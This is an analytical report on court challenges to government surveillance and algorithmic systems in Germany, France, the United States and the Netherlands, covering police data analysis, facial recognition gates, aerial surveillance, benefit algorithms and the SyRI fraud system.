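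The more intrusive the powers a law grants, the stronger the justification must be. The intrusion is greater if the law lets police use more data, covers witnesses and victims as well as suspects, or lets the platform load whole databases automatically. The method of analysis matters just as much. Checking a known name against a list is a mild intrusion, while an open search for statistical anomalies is much more serious. The court considered it particularly serious for software to rate how dangerous a person is.

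| What the law lets police do | What has to justify an analysis |
|---|---|
| Use broad data and open-ended methods that can produce detailed profiles of people | An identifiable danger to something especially important, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Use only limited data and methods, so that the intrusion is clearly smaller | Either an identifiable danger to something of considerable weight, or the protection of something especially important without such a danger |
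| Find only what officers could have found by hand, more slowly, or identify dangerous places without producing information about people | The ordinary rules on reusing data |

An identifiable danger is a lower threshold than an imminent one. Police need facts, beyond general experience of crime, that show what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and who is involved, at least well enough to target the measure at them.

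The judges were strictest about software that learns from data. A parliament that wants a lower threshold than identifiable danger must expressly exclude such software in the statute. Police may use it only with special safeguards, because people might be unable to check how it reached a result. The judges also warned that when software comes from private companies or foreign states, outsiders might manipulate or access the data unnoticed. They did not name Palantir in this passage, but as Hesse's supplier it is an obvious example.

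Neither state's law put any real limit on the data or methods the police could use. The police could in principle create "comprehensive profiles of persons, groups and circles with a single click". The laws therefore fell in the top row of the table, which requires an identifiable danger, and the general aim of preventing serious crime fell far short of that requirement.

The governments of Hesse and Hamburg replied that their police did not do this and that the technology could not do it anyway. Hamburg's parliament had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to signal that it did not want self-learning software, but the judges saw no real difference between the two words. They held that the severity of an intrusion depends on what the law permits, regardless of what officials intend or what the technology can currently do.

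The German judges weighed the worst that the statute allowed, whereas the English judges in the South Wales case weighed the small effect on one man. The German approach greatly helps early challengers because it requires no evidence about how the software performed. It can lead a court to strike down laws over abuses that nobody is planning, but a government that plans no abuses loses little by writing the limits into the statute, and a later government could not then ignore them. In 2019 the Indian crime records bureau offered only assurances about its own procedures, which the German court would not have accepted.

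### What use of the system added

Because Hesse had used its system, the court had evidence that Hamburg could not supply. The ministry told the judges that it routinely treated all the data on the platform as suitable for every analysis. Everyone at the hearing agreed that officers were not labelling data by its source, although both states required labels, with wide exemptions. Without labels, it was hard to keep out information from phone taps. The federal data protection commissioner said that a single request for the phones connected to a mast yielded about 100,000 pieces of data, and his Hesse counterpart reported that two years of such data were accessible. The Hesse commissioner, who had inspected the system, thought the law unconstitutional. He added that police had consulted him only in 2019, about five general orders, and that all later use was based on those orders.

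The judges used some of these facts to explain why the phrase "justified individual cases" set no effective limit. The ruling did not depend on them, because the judges struck down Hamburg's law without any such evidence.

### Void in Hamburg, tolerated in Hesse

The two states lost on the same ground, but the remedies differed. The judges declared Hamburg's crime prevention power void. They declared Hesse's incompatible with the constitution but let the police keep using it until the state passed a new law, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

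The judges set conditions for those seven and a half months. Police had to suspect, based on specific facts, that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime, and to expect similar crimes that would endanger life or the security of the state. An officer had to explain this in writing each time, including why the data was suitable. Police could not use data from phone taps, bugged homes, undercover officers or similarly intrusive sources.

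The court explained the different remedies by how much the police needed the power. Regular police work in Hesse depended on it, while nothing suggested that the Hamburg police meant to use it in the short or medium term. The comparison is unusually clean because the two laws had nearly the same wording and the same judges decided both cases on the same day. It supports the view that a challenge before first use can win a stronger remedy, since a judge can cancel an unused power without disrupting anything. However, this is only one pair of cases, and the court also treated Hesse leniently because its police had not used the power to its full extent. It might have treated a force that had done so more harshly.

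Hamburg's stronger remedy did not protect more people, however. The ruling there prevented analyses that had not yet begun, although they were a realistic prospect because the city could easily have ordered Bavaria's software. In Hesse, it put conditions on about 12,000 analyses a year. If police there used the power at that rate throughout, they ran more than 40,000 analyses under an unconstitutional law between the filing of the complaint and the judgment. Both states kept the power to run analyses to avert a danger, so Hesse could continue with its other 2,000 a year as before.

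### New laws and new complaints

Only Hesse had a deadline to improve its rules, although DW reported that both states now had to do so. Hamburg could do without the power, which its police had not been using.

Hesse rewrote section 25a in the summer of 2023. On 21 June 2024 six people went back to the Constitutional Court with a complaint against the new version, again represented by Singelnstein. In *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, Singelnstein (2024) challenged all three powers that the section now lists and the accompanying data rules. Other parliaments have passed laws on police data analysis since the judgment, and two of these laws had drawn constitutional complaints by September 2026, according to Bäuerle's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026). The dispute may outlast Hesse's software, because the state's Palantir licence is due to expire in 2027, according to ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software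 "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026).

The judgment encouraged new laws partly because it was so detailed. The detectives' union BDK read it as confirming that police may use automated analysis to prevent serious crime, and as a guide to drafting the necessary rules. That reading is fair, since the judges accepted such analysis in principle and the campaigners won limits on the software rather than a ban. In May 2023 Germany's data protection authorities urged police and intelligence services to observe those limits, in the DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023).

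Parliaments have been less careful than the court. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, found it hard to understand why legislators had made so little use of the options the judges set out, above all the choice of which databases to include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, went further, arguing that police already intrude seriously on people's rights when they permanently pool the records of suspects, victims and witnesses, before anyone runs an analysis. The current laws set no storage limits for the pool, and he considers them unconstitutional for that reason alone. If the court agrees, a challenger will be able to point to a present harm as soon as a state fills the database, even if no officer has searched it.

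### The Marseille school gates

The French case concerned a single trial of facial recognition gates at two lycées (upper secondary schools), Ampère in Marseille and Les Eucalyptus in Nice. The regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur approved the trial in December 2018, along with an agreement with the two schools and the American technology company Cisco. The gates would recognise pupils who had signed up, and a second function would follow people's movements, including those of visitors the system could not identify. In a parliamentary question, the left-wing politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon put the number of volunteers at about 100 out of roughly 1,000 pupils (Mélenchon, in *Caméras biométriques dans des lycées de la région PACA*). The region's president, Renaud Muselier, wanted to extend the gates to every lycée in the region after the trial, according to the French human rights league,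 one of the claimants (LDH (2020)).

The league sued together with the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, a parents' federation and a teachers' union. The stamp on their application shows that it reached the Marseille administrative court at 11.32 pm on 14 February 2019 (La Quadrature du Net (2019)). That was exactly two months after the vote, which is the usual time limit for such claims in France.

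In October 2019, before the judges ruled, the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, opposed the gates as disproportionate, according to INA's *La CNIL refuse l'installation de caméras à comparaison faciale dans des lycées* (2019). *First Ever Decision of a French Court Applying GDPR to Facial Recognition* (2020) reports that Muselier accused the CNIL of "dusty ideology" and that the mayor of Nice, Christian Estrosi, also attacked it. The trial never began, although the same article describes the gates as though pupils had used them. The region told the court that the trial had not started because the CNIL had not authorised it.

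The region then argued that there was nothing left to decide. In its judgment of 27 February 2020, the court disagreed because the council had neither repealed nor withdrawn its decision, so the decision could still be annulled (Tribunal administratif de Marseille (2020)). A formal withdrawal would probably have ended the case, as it did with India's social media hub, but without one the court went on to rule against the region.

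The court held the union's claim inadmissible because its co-secretary could not show that its board had authorised her to sue. It also refused to examine the council's approval of the Cisco agreement, because outsiders who object to a public contract must bring a different kind of claim, and only if the contract harms their interests directly enough. The court did examine the decision to start the trial and found it unlawful on two grounds.

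The region had no power to make the decision. French regions are responsible for school buildings, catering and maintenance, but the law expressly excludes the supervision of pupils, and security is the head teacher's job. The judges rejected the region's argument that it had only supplied equipment, finding that it had launched the trial itself. They also held that the schools' agreement could not give it that power.

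The trial also broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which bans using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. The region relied on consent, which it planned to obtain through a form signed by each pupil or, for minors, by their parents. The judges did not think this was enough, because pupils are under the authority of the people running the school and may not feel free to refuse. Another exception covers important public interests, but the region had not argued that quicker and safer entry checks were such an interest, or that badges, with ordinary cameras if needed, would be inadequate.

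The judges had sufficient grounds to annul the decision, so they did not rule on the claimants' other arguments, including the lack of an impact assessment before the vote. They ordered the region to pay the three remaining claimants €1,000 in total. The annulment took effect without a transition period. None was needed because pupils were still entering both schools in the usual way.

The claimants' lawyer, Alexis Fitzjean O Cobhthaigh, told AFP he believed this was the first French judgment on facial recognition in public space (*La justice interdit la reconnaissance faciale dans des lycées*, 2020). The court's digest of its rulings gives it a narrower heading, about the limits of a region's powers (Tribunal administratif de Marseille). Those limits alone would not stop a head teacher from installing the same gates. The consent ground would also apply to a head teacher, but a first-instance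 ruling does not bind other courts.

The CNIL was mainly responsible for keeping the gates from opening, since its opinion came four months before the judgment. The lawsuit added an annulment, which the region could not dismiss as a regulator's opinion. It also left the region without trial results to support extending the gates to other schools. If the region tried again, offering pupils a badge as an alternative would make their consent more convincing, but it would also show that the school could run its entrance without scanning anyone's face.

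## United States: Baltimore's surveillance flights and the need to show injury

Opponents of police surveillance planes in Baltimore sued before the first flight, just as the claimants in Hamburg and Marseille had sued over systems that had not yet run. They also won, but nearly eight months after the flights had stopped. Their suit was still unusually early for the United States, where most people who sue over a government algorithm do so after it has harmed them.

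### What the planes recorded

Baltimore's police first tried aerial surveillance in secret. In August 2016 journalists revealed that Persistent Surveillance Systems, an Ohio contractor, had been photographing the city from the air for months, and the police dropped the project after a public outcry. In December 2019 the police commissioner, Michael Harrison, announced a six-month trial of aerial surveillance. Because of the pandemic, the police replaced two of their three public meetings with presentations on Facebook. On 1 April 2020 the city's Board of Estimates approved the contract, which Arnold Ventures, a private foundation, paid for. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states, recounts this history in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021).

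Each plane took one photograph a second, covering about 32 square miles. A person appeared as one or a few pixels and a car as 15 to 20, so nobody could recognise a face or read a licence plate from the air. The photographs were useful because analysts could follow movement from one to the next. When detectives asked about a shooting, an analyst found the time and place in the stored images, marked the dots for people and cars there, and followed each one forwards or backwards in time. If a dot passed a street camera or a licence plate reader, the analyst knew which moment of ground footage might show the face or the plate.

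The programme was hardly AI. Software stitched the photographs together and showed when a track passed a ground camera, but people did the tracking. An analyst needed at least two hours to follow someone through one hour of images, according to Friedman, Heydari and Isaacs (2020) in *Brief of the Policing Project as Amicus Curiae*. All three work at the Policing Project, a New York University group that audited the trial's effect on civil liberties at the city's request. Police used the automated tools on the ground. In one case, detectives ran facial recognition on footage from a shop camera after an analyst had worked out when the suspect walked past.

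The case still matters for AI systems because it was about whether police may record everyone's movements and decide later whom to look up. The same question applies to networks of cameras that recognise faces or number plates.

### A trial shorter than the appeal

Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, a think tank that works for Baltimore's Black residents, sued on 9 April 2020 with two individuals, Erricka Bridgeford and Kevin James. The ACLU of Maryland, the civil liberties group that represented them, describes Bridgeford as the co-founder of an anti-violence group and James as a community organiser and hip-hop musician. The claimants argued that the flights would be warrantless searches, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally forbids, and would deter people from meeting freely.

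Judge Richard Bennett held a telephone hearing that afternoon and barred the planes from collecting images until he heard arguments on 21 April. He let the police continue their preparations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. On 24 April he refused a preliminary injunction, the American equivalent of an interim injunction.

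| Date | In court | The planes and their images |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2020 | Claimants sue; judge temporarily bars image collection | Contractor prepares to fly |
| 24 April 2020 | Judge refuses the injunction; claimants appeal the same day | Police are free to launch |
| 1 May 2020 | Appeals court agrees to speed up the written arguments | Flights begin |
| 20 July 2020 | Appeals court refuses to bring the hearing forward | Flights continue |
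| 31 October 2020 | Appeal still undecided | Last flight |
| 5 November 2020 | Three appeal judges rule for the police, 2–1 | Police still request analysis of stored images |
| 3 February 2021 | Full court is preparing to rehear the case | City ends the contract after most images have been deleted |
| 24 June 2021 | Full court rules for the claimants, 8–7 | Police hold 14.2 percent of the images |

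Bennett's first order shows that a federal judge can stop a launch within hours. But after he refused the injunction, the claimants depended on the appeal timetable, and the police opposed both their requests to speed it up. The first appeal ruling came five days after the last flight.

### The argument from phone records

The Fourth Amendment covers only searches, and police generally carry out a search when they invade privacy that people reasonably expect to have. For a long time, this rule gave people little protection on public streets. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that police could use a radio beeper to follow a car, because anyone could have watched it drive past. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five justices thought that 28 days of GPS tracking did invade privacy. Then in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court held that police had carried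 out a search when they obtained a suspect's past phone locations from his network, because people do not expect the police to be able to reconstruct all their movements over a long period.

Chief Judge Roger Gregory, writing for the majority of the Fourth Circuit, concluded that *Carpenter* applied to the surveillance flights. The contractor was to keep images for 45 days, so police could choose a person and retrace their movements over the previous six weeks. He compared this to fitting everyone in the city with an ankle monitor.

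Bennett had thought the tracking too patchy for that. He described the images as "a series of anonymous dots traversing a map of Baltimore" and noted that the planes did not fly at night. Gregory replied that the GPS and phone data in the earlier cases also had gaps. Most people move around by day and sleep at home, so an analyst who follows a dot to a house in the evening can often pick it up there the next morning. The claimants had also submitted a study of phone records from about 1.5 million people, in which four random points singled out 95 percent of them.

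The majority therefore held that police carry out a search when they access the images, and that doing so without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. Like the German Constitutional Court, the majority judged the system by what police could learn from it, even though each image alone revealed very little.

### The dissent, and what the auditors found

Judge Harvie Wilkinson wrote the main dissent. He had also written the November ruling for the police, from which Gregory had dissented.

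On privacy, he argued that *Carpenter* was a narrow decision about a far more intrusive technology. The phone records in that case gave about 101 locations a day, cheaply and for a person the police already suspected. The planes' tracks covered at most twelve hours and took hours of labour to produce, and police used them to identify strangers at the scene of a violent crime. The Supreme Court had also allowed police to photograph a back garden from a plane at 1,000 feet, which he thought more intrusive than recording people as dots in a street.

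Wilkinson also objected to judges halting an experiment on so little evidence, writing that "Facts in our profession are rocks, and the majority rules on sand." Bennett had only a few weeks and a record of under 100 pages. Baltimore had 348 murders in 2019 and 335 in 2020, and the city had planned a limited trial with outside evaluators.

Evidence from the trial undermines his first argument. Friedman and colleagues found that police had begun making "supplemental requests" that did not start from a crime scene. In one, analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother over two days and tracked the people who came and went. In another, they followed a vehicle over three days and listed eleven places where it stopped. The contractor had told Bennett that the system could not reliably monitor a particular person over several days. The police had also assured the courts that the contractor would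 delete most images after 45 days, but it kept most of them. The auditors told the city's lawyers about the errors before the first appeal hearing, and said the correction the lawyers then filed was still misleading.

The same findings partly support his second argument. Before the flights, Bennett could judge the system only from the contract, the police presentations, the contractor's description and research on other technology. Wilkinson was right that this was a poor basis for findings of fact. But the errors favoured the police, and waiting for better evidence meant letting the searches happen. The majority said it did not rely on the audit, because the capabilities were already clear from the documents Bennett had. That is mostly convincing, as the contract provided for linking the planes with street cameras and plate readers.

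Wilkinson's point about labour will matter less in future cases. If software followed the dots automatically, tracking would take little labour, and the planes' images would be much more like the phone records in *Carpenter*.

### Why the case survived the end of the flights

A federal court cannot decide a case that has become moot, which happens when no order it could make would still help the winning side. In February 2021 the city's acting solicitor said publicly that ending the contract would make the appeal moot. The day after the vote to end the contract, the city asked the court to dismiss the appeal.

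The claimants avoided this because in April 2020 they had asked the judge to stop the police from flying the planes and also from "collecting or accessing any images". The police still held 953,337 cropped images and the analysts' reports, which related to about 200 criminal cases, roughly 150 of them still open. An order could still stop officers from looking at this material. The claimants were also more likely than most residents to appear in the images, because their work took them to places where shootings had just happened. The majority thought this interest was enough, however small.

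Wilkinson would have dismissed the appeal in a single paragraph. He pointed out that even the majority did not expect the police to destroy the images or withhold them from prosecutors and defendants, so the order would change little. He described the remedy fairly, but the flights lasted six months and the first appeal took longer, so a strict approach would let many short trial programs end before an appeal court could rule on them. The dissenters answered that the rest of the case could have continued before Bennett.

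If the claimants had asked only for the planes to be grounded, they would probably have lost on this point. Anyone who challenges a pilot program in a US court therefore has good reason to ask for an order about the data as well.

### What the claimants won

Bennett issued the injunction on 29 November 2021, and the two sides settled in February 2022. The police agreed not to restart the programme, to stop using its data, to delete whatever the settlement did not exempt and to pay $99,000 towards the claimants' legal fees. They could still share existing reports with the prosecution and defence in criminal cases already under way on the day of the appeal ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes that the court kept the power to enforce the settlement, which makes it stronger than an ordinary promise to stop.

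The claimants did not stop the flights, however. The pilot programme ended on schedule with mixed results, and the new mayor, who took office in December 2020, opposed it. RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small* (2021) estimated that the planes may have helped solve 11 extra serious crimes. They provided evidence on only 10 percent of the crimes they were meant to help with, partly because they flew only by day and the contractor never used the planned third plane. Among crimes that police had not solved within a day, the clearance rate was 7 percentage points higher for cases with aerial evidence than for similar cases without it. If the planes had helped solve many more crimes under a mayor who supported them, the city might well have renewed the contract before the full court ruled.

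The ruling matters more for later cases than for Baltimore. It binds federal trial judges in five states, where plaintiffs can cite it against other systems that record a whole population's movements. Judges elsewhere may disagree with it, because it came from a divided court at a preliminary stage and the Supreme Court never reviewed it.

### Why most Americans have to wait for harm

The Baltimore claimants could sue before launch because there was little doubt that the planes would photograph them. The police had published the plan, the contract had a start date, and the cameras would cover about 90 percent of the city. Few government systems are this indiscriminate or this well publicized before they start.

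Federal judges apply the injury requirement strictly. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a law on intercepting foreigners' communications on the day it was enacted. The Supreme Court threw out the case by five votes to four because the claimants could not show that the government would intercept their own calls and emails. The Court held that the harm had to be "certainly impending", and that the claimants could not create an injury by spending money to avoid surveillance they merely feared.

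The rule is hardest on people who object to a targeted system, since the government rarely tells them whether they are targets. The rule also makes it hard to sue over a wrong result that nobody has acted on. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), decided the day after the Baltimore ruling, a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a list of terrorists and other suspects. The Supreme Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses. By the same logic, if a government risk model wrongly flags someone, that person may have no claim for damages until an official uses the flag.

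People whom an AI system has already harmed rarely have trouble establishing standing. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who had allegedly relied on a facial recognition match alone to have him arrested for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", but Osorio could get that ruling only because he had already been jailed.

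State courts set their own rules on standing, some of them more generous, but challengers there also often sue only after a system is in use. In October 2026 the ACLU's San Diego branch and a group for new Americans asked a state judge to end the city's contracts for licence plate readers and have the cameras, which were already in use, removed, according to Daylight San Diego's *ACLU and PANA sue to end Flock surveillance in San Diego* (2026). The same month a state court dismissed a challenge to warrantless searches of San Jose's stored plate data. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, contrasted that defeat with a federal decision that such readers amount to mass surveillance. They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented the San Jose claimants.

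### Suits to force a privacy assessment

The federal E-Government Act of 2002 seems to offer a way around the need to show injury. It requires federal agencies to assess the privacy risks of a new collection of personal data before they begin it, and to publish the assessment where practicable. An agency that skips this step has broken the law before collecting any data.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington, tried to enforce the duty several times. In 2017 it sued a presidential commission that was asking the states for their voter records. The federal appeals court in Washington held that EPIC had no standing. The court reasoned that Congress had required the assessments to protect individuals' privacy, that EPIC, as an organisation, had no such privacy, and that it had no general right to the information either.

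EPIC sued again, this time on behalf of its members, who would have to answer a planned census question on citizenship. In 2019 the same court ordered that case dismissed too, because a missing or late assessment did not in itself invade anyone's privacy. Neither dispute was about AI, but EPIC later sued the Postal Service over a programme that used facial recognition and monitored social media. A federal judge dismissed that suit in 2022, again for lack of standing.

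The duty therefore binds agencies but is very hard for outsiders to enforce. In the UK, by contrast, a faulty assessment was one of the grounds on which Edward Bridges won.

### Benefits and teacher scores

The best-known American victories over government algorithms rest mainly on due process, the constitutional rule that the state may not take someone's property without a fair procedure. Courts count welfare benefits and many public jobs as property here. A due process claim normally requires that the state has taken something or is about to, so it suits people the system has already hurt.

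In Idaho, the state used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many budgets fell sharply. Officials at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. After several claimants sued in 2012, the court made the state hand over the formula, which was a spreadsheet. Its designers had discarded about two-thirds of the original records because of errors. In 2016 a federal judge held that the budget tool violated due process, and the state agreed in a settlement to replace it.

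In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set home care hours, which nurses had previously set using their own judgment. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her weekly help cut from 56 hours to 32. Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas later found that the software miscounted some conditions, including cerebral palsy. But a state judge struck the system down in 2018 because officials had adopted it without giving the public proper notice. That flaw had nothing to do with how the software performed and existed from the first day, so a person with standing could have raised it before anyone lost care.

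The Houston teachers who sued over their performance scores could not check them. The software company kept its method secret, and the school district refused to correct individual mistakes because changing one teacher's data meant recalculating everyone's score. In 2017 a federal judge rejected most of the teachers' claims but let the due process claim go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to detect an error that could get them fired. The district settled that autumn.

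These cases exposed errors that someone suing before deployment could hardly have found, such as the miscounted conditions in Arkansas. The claimants could identify people with specific losses, and in Idaho they could obtain the formula through the court.

### Medicare's AI trial in 2026

One of the best documented recent disputes began within three months of a system's launch. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, started a programme called WISeR in six states. Doctors there must request approval before giving certain treatments if they want to be sure that Medicare will pay, and private companies use AI to evaluate the requests. CMS had announced the plan in June 2025, so opponents had about six months to act before it started.

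On 25 March the foundation sued CMS under the Freedom of Information Act (EFF, 2026). It asked for records about the programme and did not ask the court to stop the programme itself. This avoided the difficulty that had defeated EPIC. Anyone may request federal records, and a person whose request an agency fails to answer properly has suffered an injury that a court can remedy, so nobody at the foundation had to be a Medicare patient.

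CMS then released its agreements with the technology companies, internal status reports, and complaints from doctors and hospitals. EFF concluded from these records that WISeR had caused widespread delays and denials of care, and it found reports of harm to patients. EFF opposes the programme, and a complaint does not prove that the AI made a wrong decision. But the records could give patients the evidence of specific losses that a due process claim needs.

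On 12 May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that WISeR counted as a rule that lawmakers could overturn. Democrats introduced resolutions to do so in both chambers, and the decision gave them 60 days to force a vote, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Unlike a lawsuit, this route does not require opponents to show an injury, but it does require a majority vote. CMS plans to run WISeR until the end of 2031.

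## The Netherlands: the SyRI welfare fraud system

Dutch campaign groups do not face the American injury requirement. In 2018 a coalition of them sued over SyRI, a system that searched pooled government records for signs of benefit and tax fraud. Two years later a court ruled that the law authorizing it violated the right to private life. The challenge came after deployment, since SyRI had been law for more than four years and officials had already completed two projects with it. But officials had used it so rarely, and kept its workings so secret, that the judges ruled mainly on the text of the law.

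### How SyRI became law

SyRI stands for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication". The Hague District Court's *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), the English version of the judgment, traces SyRI's origins to earlier projects that linked government records. In 2005 officials began one called Waterproof, which compared the water use of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities with the living situation they had declared. Very low use could mean that a claimant lived elsewhere with a partner. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators moved such work into a closed environment they called the black box, where they developed risk profiles until 2010.

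According to Maranke Wieringa's *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* (2023), the authority objected to the black box too, because it had no legal basis. The government responded with a bill to provide one. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, both criticised the bill, but in autumn 2013 both houses of parliament passed it as a *hamerstuk*, a bill approved without debate. The law took effect on 1 January 2014, and a decree in September 2014 listed the data officials could use. Members of parliament later admitted they had missed the law's significance.

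### From pooled records to a risk report

A search began when two or more public bodies asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run SyRI. Municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service, the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate and two national benefits agencies, UWV and SVB, could take part. Their request had to state the aim, the data each body would supply and the risk model they wanted to use. A steering group of interested agencies advised the minister, who announced the start date in the Government Gazette. The law required no other notice to residents.

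The decree allowed 17 categories of data, including data on work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, permits and whether a person had health insurance. The participating bodies sent their records to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. It replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, and kept a separate key file showing which code belonged to whom.

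The foundation's software then checked the coded records against the risk model, a set of indicators that might point to fraud. The state told the court that each indicator carried points, that less probable indicators carried more, and that anyone whose total fell below a fixed cut-off dropped out. It gave the example of a person who received social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as a married one. The government's explanation of the bill mentioned a bank balance that had grown enormously in a year.

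The foundation used the key file to restore the identities of those above the cut-off and sent their data to analysts at the Inspectorate. It had to destroy the rest within four weeks. The analysts removed false positives and made the final selection. The minister then issued a risk report on each person or company selected, marking them as worth investigating for fraud.

A risk report was not proof, and no agency could penalise anyone because of the report alone. But it could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. People could find out about a report by asking to see the register, but the law did not require anyone to notify them.

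The codes gave some protection to people the model did not flag, since no official read their combined records by name, but the codes did not help people the model flagged wrongly.

### Five projects in poor neighbourhoods

The Inspectorate had validated only one risk model, which it used to search whole neighbourhoods. At the hearing the state confirmed that it had applied SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The neighbourhood projects were also officially meant to improve living conditions and offer help to people who avoided care. In *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, Vervloesem (2020) quotes Maranke Wieringa, who doubted that a tool built to catch fraudsters was a good starting point for this kind of help.

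Four municipalities began five projects after SyRI became law. The table draws on Wieringa and on The Correspondent, a Dutch journalism site, which reported the figures for Bloemhof and Hillesluis.

| Area | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven | 2015 | Finished. Data problems forced staff to work around SyRI for half of the investigation, and they did not use it for the other half. |
| Afrikaanderwijk, Rotterdam | 2016 | The city cancelled after a month for lack of capacity. |
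| Capelle aan den IJssel | April 2016 | Finished. SyRI found nothing that other methods had not, and officials pursued none of its leads. |
| Bloemhof and Hillesluis, Rotterdam | Early 2018 | SyRI flagged 1,263 of 12,000 addresses. The mayor stopped the project in July 2019. |
| Schalkwijk, Haarlem | Early 2018 | The city cancelled in 2019, citing lack of time. |

In June 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not detected a single case of fraud. This does not prove that the model flagged the wrong people, since Eindhoven barely managed to use it and Capelle never followed up the leads it produced. But after five years of work, the government had no successes to report and could not say how often the flags were correct.

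### Building a coalition

The Platform for the Protection of Civil Rights, a network of Dutch privacy groups, had been discussing SyRI at its monthly meetings since 2014. Its chair, Tijmen Wisman, was then writing a doctorate in law. He and his colleagues got Jelle Klaas, a human rights lawyer looking for test cases, interested in SyRI. Klaas thought a lawsuit was the best option because parliament had already passed the law and it was too late to lobby against it.

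The campaigners first tried to find out how the system worked by filing a freedom of information request at the end of 2016. The request covered 113 documents, but the ministry released only 12 in full and 52 in part, some with little more than the title legible. It withheld audit reports and privacy impact assessments, which the campaigners needed to judge whether SyRI was proportionate. The request helped show that officials had used SyRI mainly in low-income areas, but the campaigners still did not know what was in the risk model.

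The coalition looked for claimants that met the Dutch rules on standing. The claimants included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), the Platform itself and Privacy First, which acts for everyone in the Netherlands. The KDVP foundation, which represented psychotherapists and their patients, and the National Client Participation Council, which speaks for benefit claimants, also joined. The claimants served their summons on 27 March 2018.

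The coalition also recruited two well-known writers, Maxim Februari and Tommy Wieringa, because television programmes would invite them. The Netherlands Trade Union Confederation, FNV, heard about the case after it had started and got the court's permission to join in September 2018. Klaas welcomed the union because it broadened the case's support beyond privacy campaigners.

The Digital Freedom Fund contributed €60,990 to the case, according to *The "SyRI" welfare fraud risk-scoring algorithm* (Vink, 2021). Members of the Platform did much of the research themselves, and four of them worked through the documents and sent drafts to the lawyers. The court awarded the winning claimants and the union €3,250.51 in costs, about 5 percent of the grant.

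### The campaign in Rotterdam

One of the coalition's lawyers said that the suit's main purpose was to start a public debate. The campaigners called their publicity drive *Bij Voorbaat Verdacht*, roughly "suspect from the outset". They wanted to explain SyRI in terms anyone could understand, which was difficult because the system was abstract and almost nobody knew whether it had searched their records. On a talk show in January 2018, Tommy Wieringa made the argument personal by asking another guest, who saw benefits in such searches, about his last test for a sexually transmitted disease. The question was effective but misleading, since the state's lawyers maintained that SyRI could not process medical data.

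The union campaigned on the street in Bloemhof and Hillesluis. In *SyRI*, a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Voeten quotes a campaigner who described telling residents that their names were "most likely" already on a government list of fraudsters. The union did this to make people angry enough to act. The claim was untrue for most residents, because SyRI had flagged only about one address in ten.

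About 80 residents came to a meeting on 19 June 2019. Eight days later some of them gave the mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, a book about corruption in politics and business, to suggest that the city should look for fraud there instead. On 2 July he told the city council that SyRI was "a Moloch of bureaucracy" and ended the project. According to Voeten, he had also discovered that the project was processing police information without his permission. If so, the project had broken the SyRI law, which did not allow the police to supply data.

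Privacy First says that several municipalities stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The evidence is good for Rotterdam, where people informally gave public and media pressure as one of the reasons. It is weaker for Haarlem, which had cancelled its project some weeks earlier for lack of time. No project was still running when the court ruled.

The coalition also got support from the United Nations. At a Digital Freedom Fund retreat in 2018, Klaas met an adviser to Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights. Alston sent the court a brief in September 2019. Such briefs are lawful but unusual in Dutch cases. He compared SyRI to inspectors knocking on every door in a poor area while leaving richer areas alone.

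### What the judges accepted

Three judges ruled on 5 February 2020. They first dismissed the claims of the two writers, who argued that SyRI could affect anyone but offered no facts to suggest that it had processed their data. The judges held that a theoretical possibility was not enough. The German Constitutional Court later took nearly the opposite view when it let individuals challenge police software that might contain their records. The Dutch court also excluded the National Client Participation Council because it was a consultative body without legal personality. The case could still proceed because four organisations remained.

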